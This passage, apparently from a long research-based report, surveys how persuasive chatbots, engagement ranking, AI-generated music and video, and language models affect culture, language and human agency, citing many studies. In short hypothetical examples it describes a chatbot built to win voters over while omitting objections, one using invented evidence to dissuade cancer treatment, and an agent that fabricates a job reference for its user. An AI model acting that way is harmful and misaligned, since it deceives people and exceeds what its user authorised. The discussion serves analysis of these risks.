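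The data can't show which explanation is correct, but they do show that people were poor at filtering the claims. Participants' belief that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. The voter can't check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and she doesn't know what the chatbot left out. She could ask it for the case against the railway, but it has been instructed to win her over. A chatbot designed to respect her judgement would give her the few most important claims, include the best objections and not hurry her. It would probably persuade fewer people, so a campaign has little reason to build it.

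Naaman calls biased autocomplete "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The description is reasonable when someone chose the bias deliberately, because people can't question an influence they haven't noticed. "Manipulation" fits less well when the bias is an unintended result of training data, but the effect on the writer's judgement may be the same.

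Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI. It covers systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The technique must be intended to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where the resulting distortion of behaviour causes significant harm or is likely to.

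A chatbot that used invented evidence to talk people out of cancer treatment could meet all of these conditions. The railway chatbot almost certainly wouldn't, since its claims are true and a changed opinion about a railway is hard to describe as significant harm. The case of biased autocomplete is less clear. A regulator might accept that it impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, but would still have to connect a few points' difference in attitudes to a particular decision and a significant harm. The ban therefore suits a fraud with identifiable victims better than a slight influence on millions of people.

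## How engagement-driven design changes what culture gets made

Feeds, assistants and persuasive chatbots affect their users, and they can also affect everyone else by changing what writers, musicians and film-makers find worth making.

Suppose a man who repairs old radios posts videos of his work. Most begin with ten quiet seconds in which he unscrews a case. One day he opens with a radio falling off a shelf, and that video gets four times as many views. The app shows him the figures within hours, so he starts the next video with a crash too, and other repairers copy him. After a year, most repair videos open with a crash, and the app trains its ranking model on how viewers respond to those videos. The model has few recent examples of quiet openings, so it predicts their appeal poorly, and a repairer who goes back to them may get too few viewers to correct the prediction.

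The supply could change in the same way even if nobody changed their style. Repairers who had always opened with a crash would earn more and post more often, and some others would give up. Researchers therefore have to follow the same people over time to find out whether makers learn from rewards.

### Learning what earns likes

The best-known study of this kind, *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021), analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. It used software trained to recognise moral outrage, meaning tweets in which someone responds to a perceived wrong with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blames somebody or wants to punish them.

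When a user got twice as many likes and shares for outrage, such as ten for an angry tweet instead of their usual five, they expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The effect is small, and people who had been tweeting for longer responded less to recent feedback. The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted and how many followers they had, but they accept that such data can't show that the likes caused the outrage.

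They therefore ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes and participants chose it more and more often. In the second, neutral tweets earned more likes for half the participants, who learned to choose those instead. The same kind of learning can make people angrier or calmer, depending on what gets rewarded. But the researchers had given participants a reason to chase likes, so the experiments don't show how much people care about likes in ordinary life.

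The 12 tweets also affected participants' first choices. When nine of them expressed outrage, roughly 83% of participants in the first experiment chose outrage first, compared with about 37% when all 12 were neutral. People may also copy more outrage than others actually feel. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote their tweets, and found that readers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage.

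Later tests on hateful and toxic posts have had mixed results. Markowitz and Taylor (2025), in *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate*, studied 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated social network. Upvotes on a hateful post predicted less hate in the user's next post but more over the following week. They also describe a study of the network Gab, where likes on hateful posts did not predict more toxic ones, and a study of X, where they did. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) followed users for seven months after a large ban. Those who had become more toxic weren't getting more positive feedback, yet their toxicity stayed about the same. Some may simply have enjoyed upsetting people.

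Politicians are closer to professional creators, because communicating with the public is part of their job. Markowitz and Taylor cite research by Frimer and colleagues on more than 1.2 million tweets by members of the US government. Uncivil tweets got more likes than civil ones, and politicians whose uncivil tweets did well then posted more of them. The research documents a change in how politicians write, but that change followed the audience's response rather than a known change in a ranking formula.

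Feedback can also improve what people make. *Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) used 11 million posts to compare Reddit users who had received positive feedback with similar users who hadn't. Those who had received it posted about 2% more per day, and their posts scored 57% higher with other users.

People who make content can misread how audiences respond to it. In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) showed posts for a racial justice organisation to about a million Facebook users. Posts with critical comments drew 43% more comments, reactions and shares than identical posts with no comments. In a companion survey experiment, similar comments reduced donations to the organisation by 7.2%. A campaigner who looked only at engagement might conclude that she should provoke her opponents more often.

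### Hits and luck

The radio repairer might also be wrong about why his video did well. People often choose what others have already chosen, so a small early lead can grow into a hit.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their choices showed how appealing each song was when nobody could follow the crowd. The researchers randomly divided everyone else among eight "worlds", where people could also see how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Each world's counts started at zero, so the experiment in effect ran the same music chart eight times.

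The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient. If there are *S* songs and *mᵢ* is song *i*'s share of downloads, it is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*mᵢ* − *mⱼ*| / (2*S* Σₖ *mₖ*).

The Gini coefficient is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song out of many gets them all. For two songs with 75% and 25% of the downloads, it is 0.25.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group without counts. The most popular songs also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. A repeat with 2,930 people who had quite different backgrounds and tastes gave similar results.

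In a second version, the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of arranging them at random, and success became both more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues attribute this to stronger social influence, but the popular songs were also at the top of the page, where people are more likely to choose them anyway. A feed ranked for engagement gives popular items both advantages. Advertising, reviews and conversations between friends, which the experiment left out, probably make luck matter more in real markets.

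If success is partly luck, makers who copy a hit may be copying features that had nothing to do with its success. For example, if a video of a repairer dropping a radio spreads because it happened to get a few early shares, other repairers might start dropping radios in their videos too.

### Variety for one person and for everyone

Recommendations can widen what each person hears while making people's listening more alike. Suppose four friends each listen to only one kind of music, and each to a different kind: folk, jazz, techno and metal. An app then fills half of everyone's listening with the same pop and hip-hop. Each friend now hears three kinds of music instead of one, but half of what they hear is the same as what the others hear. Researchers could therefore conclude that variety had risen or fallen, depending on whether they measured it within each person's listening or between the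 friends.

Ranking by overall popularity tends to make people's choices more alike, as the music experiment showed. Personalised ranking can instead separate audiences, as it did when D'Ignazi and colleagues tailored news lists to readers' politics. Neither experiment followed people for months on a commercial service, where they also search for things themselves and get tired of the same songs.

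Personalisation can be very good for niche work. If one person in 2,000 enjoys Faroese choral music, a town of 20,000 has only ten, too few to fill a concert hall. A streaming service with 50 million users has 25,000 such listeners, and it can recommend the music to people who have never heard of it. A choir that could once sell only to its neighbours might then afford another recording.

The software needs some listeners to learn from, though, and most new work starts with almost none. In a random sample of 25,953 YouTube videos from 2024, the median number of views was 41, according to *이것도 AI 쓰레기였어?*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS. Many of these are probably family clips that nobody expected strangers to watch, so the figure doesn't show how much good work goes unseen.

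### When a song costs almost nothing to make

Generative AI lets someone make a complete song in minutes. The French streaming service Deezer has been detecting fully AI-generated songs since January 2025, when it received about 10,000 a day. Anadolu Agency's *AI-generated music floods streaming platforms* reports that no other major service publishes comparable figures. The table uses Deezer's figures from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, and from two Music In Africa reports, *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply*. The last column is calculated from the other two.

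| Date | AI-generated tracks per day | Share of all uploads | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | about 91,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | about 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | about 95,000 |

By June 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But the number of other tracks hardly changed over the year to April, so AI songs seem so far to have added to human-made uploads rather than replaced them. The figures are rounded, and the last column includes songs that musicians made with some help from AI. The figures also depend on Deezer's detector. Clubic's *Musique générée par IA* reports the company's claim that the detector misses about two AI songs in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than one human song in 10,000.

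Few people listen to AI songs. They account for 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, according to Deezer's announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). If the fraudulent share is still 85%, genuine plays of AI songs make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer.

The fraud exploits how services pay musicians. Spotify, Apple Music and others divide a pool of money according to each artist's share of total streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains. Suppose a service has £1 million to share among 100 million plays, or 1p per play. If someone's bots add two million fake plays and the service doesn't notice, the fraudster collects about £19,600 that would have gone to other artists. Fake plays are easier to hide when songs are cheap to make. A million plays of one unknown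 song would look suspicious, but they might go unnoticed if spread across 10,000 songs, at a hundred plays each.

Songs that are cheap to make also change the incentives of people who don't cheat. Suppose a song has a one in 1,000 chance of earning £1,000, so it earns £1 on average. Someone who spends £100 recording it will probably lose money, and needs another reason to make it. Someone who can generate a song for 5p makes an average profit of 95p per song, and has a reason to upload thousands. Engadget's *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (2026) calls this "a numbers game". The law firm Venable (2026) thinks the main danger is the change in incentives rather than abundance itself.

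Kulveit and colleagues worry about a culture that AI systems make for one another. Bots playing AI songs are a weak early example, because hardly anyone hears these songs and their main effect is to take money from musicians. That could still reduce the amount of human-made music if fewer people can earn a living from it.

### AI video in feeds

AI-generated video seems to be reaching more people. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, examined 10,742 TikTok videos and judged 59% of those shown to new accounts to be AI "slop", meaning low-quality material generated in bulk. *TikTok Shows 3x More AI Slop Than YouTube, Report Finds* (Southern, 2026) puts YouTube's rate at roughly a third of TikTok's. SBS reports much higher shares in children's material, including 97% of videos tagged #cartoonkids.

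A new account has no viewing history, so these figures don't show what regular users see. They also count what the app showed, not what people chose to keep watching. But the experiment on X suggested that the first weeks on a feed may have lasting effects. A young child also may not know that the cartoon teaching her to count has the numbers wrong.

Deezer keeps fully AI-generated songs out of its recommendations, and they get few plays. In the TikTok test, AI videos filled most of a new user's feed. This contrast fits the view that design determines how much AI-made work people encounter, although music and short videos differ in other ways. For example, people often replay a favourite song for years, which they rarely do with a 20-second clip.

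Other platforms have begun to restrict AI-made work. Bandcamp bans music that is wholly or substantially AI-generated. Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* reports that Spotify plans to label AI artists and exclude them from recommendations, and that TIDAL has stopped paying royalties on AI tracks. YouTube has been more permissive. According to Webtekno's *YouTube, Yapay Zekâ ile Üretilen Birçok Video Türünün Para Kazanmasını Durduruyor*, it bars three kinds of video from earning advertising money: repetitive template videos, disturbing or manipulative images such as animals in danger, and AI personalities that give advice on subjects such as health and money.

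Creative Bloq's writer thinks business models explain the difference. An AI song takes royalties from musicians whom a subscription service wants to keep, whereas an extra video gives YouTube another place to sell advertising. This is plausible but incomplete. Snap also depends mainly on advertising, yet The Decoder's *Snap and LinkedIn are fighting back* reports that it has stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed. Advertisers may not want to appear beside slop, and users may leave if they see too much of it.

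### What listeners say and what they play

Deezer commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey 9,000 people in eight countries about AI-generated music. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that 80% wanted it labelled and 69% thought fully AI-generated music threatened musicians' livelihoods. Among streaming users, 61% would listen to fully AI-generated music at least once out of curiosity, but Music Week's *Deezer/Ipsos survey reveals 1 in 2 users now have AI music* (2026) reports that 43% would skip it without listening. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it benefits from concern about AI-generated music.

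Labels matter because people can't reliably identify AI music by listening. In the 2025 survey, 97% of people failed a test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, one person in eight would have passed by guessing. Only 3% passed, so many people probably made the same mistake, such as taking the AI songs for human ones.

The 2026 survey also found that 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists. Yet 57% of more than 53,000 people who moved to Deezer from other services that October had at least one such track. A tiny share of AI music would be enough to produce that figure. If one saved song in 250 were AI-generated and the songs were spread at random, someone with 200 saved songs would have a 55% chance of having at least one.

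Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that people replay AI songs they like as they would any others but feel much less attached to the artists (*Deezer to launch AI music filter as survey finds user demand*, The Straits Times). If he is right, human musicians may keep an advantage in concerts and fan clubs even when their recordings have none. Background music for shops and videos would be more exposed to competition from AI, because few people care who made it.

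### Taste, cheap tools and older commercial pressure

These changes may have causes other than engagement ranking. The increase in AI songs, for instance, owes more to cheap production. Uploads of AI songs to Deezer rose ninefold while the service excluded those it detected from its recommendations. Uploaders may have hoped to do better on other services, but they could hardly have uploaded so many songs anywhere if each had needed a studio.

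Audiences also have preferences, and some people enjoy watching a radio fall to the floor. But those preferences can't explain why the popularity of the same 48 songs differed across eight similar groups, or why participants in the outrage experiments became calmer when neutral tweets earned more likes.

Commercial pressure is much older than ranking software, but penny newspaper editors could see only how many copies an issue sold, not which paragraph made someone stop reading. Creators today get figures for every post, and a platform can change what it rewards for all of them on the same day.

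When a platform changes what it counts, researchers can test competing explanations for why creators' work changes. On 24 August 2026, YouTube began to count a view of a long video as soon as playback starts, rather than after about 10 to 30 seconds. Creative Bloq reports that creators expect this to favour videos with tempting thumbnails and little else, while YouTube says it brings its figures into line with TikTok's and Instagram's. If creators respond to what platforms count, thumbnails on YouTube should have become more sensational within weeks, while the same people's work on other platforms should not have changed in a similar way. A slow change across every platform would point to taste or older commercial pressure, and a change limited to channels that mass-produce AI video would point to cheap production. However, YouTube's ranking may not use the public view count, so finding no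 change would be weak evidence that creators don't respond to what platforms count.

A platform could run a cleaner test by hiding likes and view counts from randomly chosen creators for six months, then comparing their videos with those of other creators. The feed would still reward some videos more than others, but these creators would find it harder to tell which. If they took up the radio-smashing trend as quickly as everyone else, they were probably copying one another rather than responding to their own numbers.

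## Whether language models narrow language, ideas and values

People pick up words and ideas from language models, often without noticing. Because hundreds of millions of people talk to a handful of models, some researchers expect homogenisation, a fall in the variety of expression or ideas across a population.

### How culture passes through a language model

According to *Machine culture*, machines alter the processes of variation, transmission and selection. With lentil soup, for example, cooks invent different versions (variation), children learn them from their parents (transmission), and families keep making the ones they like (selection).

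A language model can take part in all of this. It can add variation by combining techniques from cuisines that no single cook knows, much as the image generator DALL·E combined an armchair with an avocado. It transmits culture when it teaches someone a traditional recipe. Brinkmann and his co-authors think models could help preserve culture, and mention attempts to revive dying languages. But models represent a community poorly when they have little training data about it, so a model that edits the recipe might replace a village's own name for the dish with a more common one. Selection happens when raters choose between answers during post-training, and when users decide which suggestions to keep.

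A model trained on far more soup recipes than any cook knows can therefore still reduce the variety of soups people make if it usually suggests the same three.

### Better stories that resemble one another

Suppose three writers each draft a story set in a lighthouse, one about a smuggler, one about a marriage and one about a storm. Each asks a language model how to improve the story, and it suggests to all of them that the keeper should find a letter from his dead father. The letter might improve every story, but if all three writers use it, their stories will be more alike. None of them can see this, because each has read only their own story.

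*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an online experiment in which some writers could get ideas for a short story from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories were more similar to one another than those by people who had worked alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off.

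In a real market, readers might correct some of this. If they tired of letters from dead fathers, a writer with a different idea would stand out. But they would have to read many such stories before they noticed the repetition, and people who use a model to write emails or school essays have no audience looking for novelty.

### ChatGPT's words in unscripted speech

Words typical of ChatGPT may appear in an essay because the writer pasted them in, but that explanation is less likely when people say them in conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for such words in podcasts. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 737,083 hours of speech from 824,634 episodes that their software had classified as unscripted conversation. To identify the words, they had OpenAI's models edit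 texts written by people and recorded which words the models added, including "delve", "showcase" and "meticulous".

People might have started to say "delve" more often anyway, so the researchers estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT. They used the synthetic control method, comparing "delve" with a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, whose use its release should not have affected. They looked for a mix whose use had followed the same path as "delve" before the release in November 2022. If both had appeared in 1% of episodes before the release, and the mix then stayed at 1% while "delve" rose to 1.44%, the estimated effect would be an increase of 44%.

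| Type of podcast | Use of "delve" 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release, compared with the stand-in | Use in the last six months of the data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

The estimate for science and technology has a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. Hardly any of the comparison words showed such a large change in the same analysis. The result for education is less certain, and sports podcasts showed a slight decline.

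Other words changed besides "delve". Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common relative to their stand-ins, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13. The more strongly ChatGPT favoured a word, the more its use tended to rise, which suggests that ChatGPT caused the change. But words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer. Someone who now says "delve" as well as "explore" has a slightly larger vocabulary, so the increase doesn't by itself show that speech became less varied.

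Use of "delve" later began to fall, around the time people started to recognise it as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI made a newer model free. OpenAI's later models also use the word less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and have stayed more common. People may therefore resist an influence once they can identify it, as the bounded view predicts, and a company can change the influence by changing its model.

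Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 native English speakers. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup". They then spent three minutes on unrelated tasks before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

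People adopt each other's words to a similar extent when they talk, so the chatbot may have triggered an ordinary habit of conversation. One model could influence far more people this way than a person can, because it talks to millions. However, the experiment measured the effect only minutes later, and the chatbot had used its chosen words repeatedly.

Neither result shows that anyone's values changed. A person can easily say "mug" instead of "cup", whereas a belief about what children owe their parents is connected to family, religion and memory. Someone can also start to say "meticulous" without caring any more or less about careful work. But some words express a judgement. If an assistant calls a partner "toxic" where a friend would have said "difficult", a user who picks up the word may also come to judge the partner more harshly. Yakura and colleagues ask whether such associations spread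 as vocabulary does, but they didn't test it.

### Indian writers and Western style

A model's suggestions can also change how people describe their own culture. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about subjects connected to their cultures, with and without AI suggestions. The suggestions saved Americans more effort than Indians, and they moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles.

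For example, a woman describing a festival to her neighbours might leave out what it is for, because they already know. If the software keeps suggesting sentences that explain the festival to an outsider, she may start writing as though her readers were American. She might want that in an application to an American university, but probably not in a letter to her aunt. The study was small and measured writing rather than beliefs, so it doesn't show that the Indian participants came to see the festival differently.

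*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) makes the broader claim that language models risk eroding the diversity of human language, perspectives and reasoning. It argues that earlier tools mostly affected particular tasks, while language models affect language itself, which people use to think and to express who they are. So far, experiments provide better evidence for a loss of diversity in wording and style than in reasoning.

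### Whether different models give the same answers

Competition between AI companies would protect variety if their models produced different ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do, using real users' questions with no single right answer, such as requests for slogans and stories. They studied more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25, each of which answered each of 100 questions 50 times.

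The researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were, on a scale where texts with the same meaning score close to 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself" when asked for a motto about success and wealth. Those two models are closely related, but DeepSeek and OpenAI models also shared whole phrases when writing an advertisement for phone cases.

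Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated questions, which was below 0.2. But two metaphors about time both mention time and are probably about the same length, so they should score higher than that even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither team asked people the same questions, so we can't tell whether models' answers are more alike than people's.

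The two teams also disagree about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and reported that the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They have since softened this claim and now describe the groups as two visually prominent regions of a chart. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 more recent models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, sculptors in 18.4%, pickpockets in 16.4% and weavers in 13.6%. The percentages total more than 100 because some answers included several metaphors.

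To measure variety, they calculated the effective number of metaphors. If *pᵢ* is the share of metaphor *i*, the effective number is

*D* = exp(−Σᵢ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

Two equally common metaphors give an effective number of 2, and ten give 10. If one is much more common than the others, the number falls towards 1. The effective number was 6.23 for the full set of answers, but only 1.86 for the 617 answers that settled on one metaphor. Of those 617, 85% used the river.

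Schaeffer and colleagues are right that the answers don't form two groups, but their data show that one idea dominates. They also found that time was among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried, so asking about time makes models look less inventive than they usually are.

### Whose values models express and whether users adopt them

Researchers can measure a model's values without studying its users, for example by giving it a survey that people in many countries have answered. Suppose 30% of people in one country and 70% in another agree that adults should live near their elderly parents. If 35% of a model's answers agree, the model is closer to the first country on that question. Its advice to a woman whose mother has just fallen ill might still differ from its survey answers, so researchers would also need to study ordinary conversations.

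Training data are one source of a model's values. *Machine culture* gives the example of models assuming that a nurse is a woman and a doctor is a man, which reflects the views of the people who dominate the data. Post-training may narrow the values further. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of many answers and found that people often disagreed about which of two good answers was better. In those cases, the preference models and other AI judges they tested matched human ratings less well. A developer who trains a model on scores from these judges may reward one group's taste as though everyone shared it. This could be part of why models resemble each other, though Jiang and colleagues didn't show that it is.

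None of this shows that users adopt a model's values. A model could lean heavily towards one country's views without persuading anyone. Even perfectly balanced answers could make people more alike if, for instance, everyone who asked about caring for a parent received the same answer and followed it.

The experiments on biased autocomplete come closer to measuring whether people adopt a model's biases, but the researchers chose those biases. An opinion about one policy is also easier to change than a deeper value. A stronger finding would be that people who had used an assistant for years made different choices about their parents, money or religion than similar people who hadn't.

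### How beliefs could lock in

Language models and people learn from each other, so small effects might build up. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines lock-in as a state in which one set of beliefs becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade, and uses a mathematical model to show how it could happen.

In their model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage of flats in a city that have damp. In each round, every person makes her own imprecise measurement, tells the AI what she now believes and hears its summary of everyone's beliefs. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each person gives the AI's summary a weight of *λ*₂. A weight of 1 means counting someone else's evidence as much as one's own, and a weight of 0.1 means counting it a tenth as much.

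People treat the AI's summary as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report the result to the AI, which counts it again. If the AI's belief starts with one unit of evidence, each person adds *λ*₂ units to her own belief. The AI then adds *λ*₁ times that amount to its belief for each of *N* − 1 people, so the original unit becomes (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ units.

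If this product is greater than 1, old evidence gains weight each time it goes round, while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early mistakes then outweigh later discoveries, and everyone becomes confident in a wrong answer. If the product is 1 or less, beliefs eventually settle on the truth. With 100 people and weights of 0.11, the product is 1.21, so old evidence counts for nearly seven times as much after going round ten times. With weights of 0.09, the product is 0.81, and the evidence counts for about an eighth as much.

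With a billion users, the threshold looks easy to cross only if the AI gives each person the same weight regardless of how many there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust in each person usually falls as a group grows. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users, *λ*₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the product is *λ*₂. Beliefs would then lock in only if people trusted the AI's evidence more than their own. That may be common when they ask about medicine or law, but less so when they ask about their own neighbourhood.

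The model also makes the strong assumptions that people never talk to one another and never realise that the AI is repeating what they told it. Qiu and colleagues accept that fact-checking, or AI systems that learn from something other than people, could prevent lock-in. The proof shows only that the group never settles on the exact truth. If the early measurements were good, the group might settle very close to it. The result is harder to apply to values, because there is no true number for people to measure.

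The researchers next used a small OpenAI model to simulate 100 people and a trusted authority. The simulated people started with varied views on four political and social questions and converged on a position near one extreme each time. But they all ran on the same model and had instructions to consult the authority, so they may have been much easier to sway than real people.

Qiu and colleagues also measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages from 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. Variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the less capable GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates, although one of these changes was weak when variety was measured in other ways. The researchers don't know why the trend changed. People may have used the updated models for different tasks, which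 would reduce variety in their messages without changing what they believe.

The loop could also reduce the supply of new knowledge. If a tenant asks an assistant about a strange clause in her lease instead of posting on a forum, she gets her answer faster, but other tenants can't read or correct it, and later models have one fewer human discussion to learn from. Developers also increasingly use models to write training data for other models. This can lead to model collapse, in which successive models become worse and less varied because they learn from earlier models' output. Researchers had hoped that fresh human language would limit the damage, but Yakura and colleagues point out that it will help less if people have started to talk like the models.

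### What happened in Go

The board game Go offers evidence that AI doesn't always narrow culture. In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that human players considered very strange. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes research by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, who found that people's games from 2018 to 2021 contained many more new opening moves and better decisions. *Computers and chess masters* describes another of Shin's studies, in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly while their peers did.

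Yet people's moves have also become more like the computer's. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that agreement between the two has risen steeply since 2017, when a strong program became publicly available. Both findings can be true. If 100 players abandon ten traditional openings for one that a program recommends, their games will have many new moves for a while but will also be more alike. According to *Machine culture*, though, players also developed moves that differed both from AlphaGo's and from anything people had played before.

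Beheim looked at 118,348 Go games between people from 1600 to 2024 and measured the variety of their first two moves with the same effective number that Schaeffer and colleagues used for metaphors. Variety reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo's victory, by which time the internet had joined many small communities of players into a few large ones. Easy communication can therefore narrow a culture without AI. After AlphaGo, variety rose moderately. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace returned to its earlier level within a few years.

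Go may be an unusually favourable case. AlphaGo's successor learned only by playing against itself, so it could find moves that no person had taught it, whereas language models learn mainly by imitating human text. Go players can also test a new move by seeing who wins. Brinkmann (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, found that people can keep and pass on a machine's discoveries if they can learn them and recognise that they work. A proof or a computer program can meet those conditions. It is much harder to show that a new way of grieving or raising a child works better, so models may add more ideas to mathematics than to family life.

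### Earlier media and more varied models

Language became more uniform long before chatbots. Printed books helped to standardise English spelling, for example, though people still used the shared spelling to write very different things. Yakura and colleagues compare today's assistants to early broadcasting, because in both cases a few sources reach a great many people. Unlike a radio presenter, however, an assistant can also rewrite a person's private letters.

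Users and developers may also be able to make a model's answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing a model's instructions reliably increased the measured variety of its answers. Jiang and colleagues had tried changing how a model picks each word, but this had little effect, and 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8 for similarity. They want developers to train models to be more varied by default, so that users don't have to know which settings to change. The default matters because someone who asks for one metaphor will probably accept a common one, even though the same model might have offered a less common one if she had asked for ten.

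Developers could instead train each person's assistant to reflect her own values. An Indian writer's assistant would then be less likely to make her sound American, and people would stay more different from one another. But Qiu and colleagues warn that this would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones, in which each person mostly hears her own opinions repeated.

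## Whether machine autonomy reduces human agency

Whether people have less say when machines act on their own depends partly on what "on their own" means. A writer who asks a language model for a metaphor still decides whether to use it, but an AI agent may cancel a subscription or write to a landlord before its user sees anything.

### Acting alone, choosing means and setting ends

Some machines are autonomous only in the sense that they work without supervision, as a thermostat does. Others also choose means and subgoals. An agent told to find a flat for under £1,200 a month, for example, decides which sites to search and which landlords to contact. A machine that also set its own goals might decide that its user should stay where she is, or abandon the search to pursue a different goal.

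Today's agents can work without supervision and choose how to pursue a goal, but experts disagree about whether any system sets its own goals. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected comments from AI experts in late 2025. One expert didn't think AI tools could create their own goals yet, and another thought the harm came from human values in the model. Others thought such goals could emerge and that nobody had a theory of how.

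The distinction can be hard to draw in practice. If a user asks an agent to find her a flat and it invents a job reference to satisfy a landlord, it has adopted a subgoal she would have forbidden, but it may still be pursuing the goal she gave it. In either case, she has lost control over the means.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the user's role. In a search for a flat, the roles might work like this:

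| User's role | What happens in the search |
|---|---|
| Operator | She chooses each site and filter, and the agent fetches the results |
| Collaborator | She and the agent draw up the shortlist together |
| Consultant | The agent runs the search and asks her how long a commute she would accept |
| Approver | The agent does everything except steps that need her permission, such as paying a deposit |
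| Observer | The agent finds and reserves a flat while she watches |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A company could put a very capable model in an agent that asks for approval before every step, or a mediocre one in an agent that never asks. This supports the view that how much control people keep depends on design. But customers buy agents to save time, and an agent that rarely asks saves more time, so developers may well give agents more autonomy as the agents become more reliable.

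### Two accounts of personal autonomy

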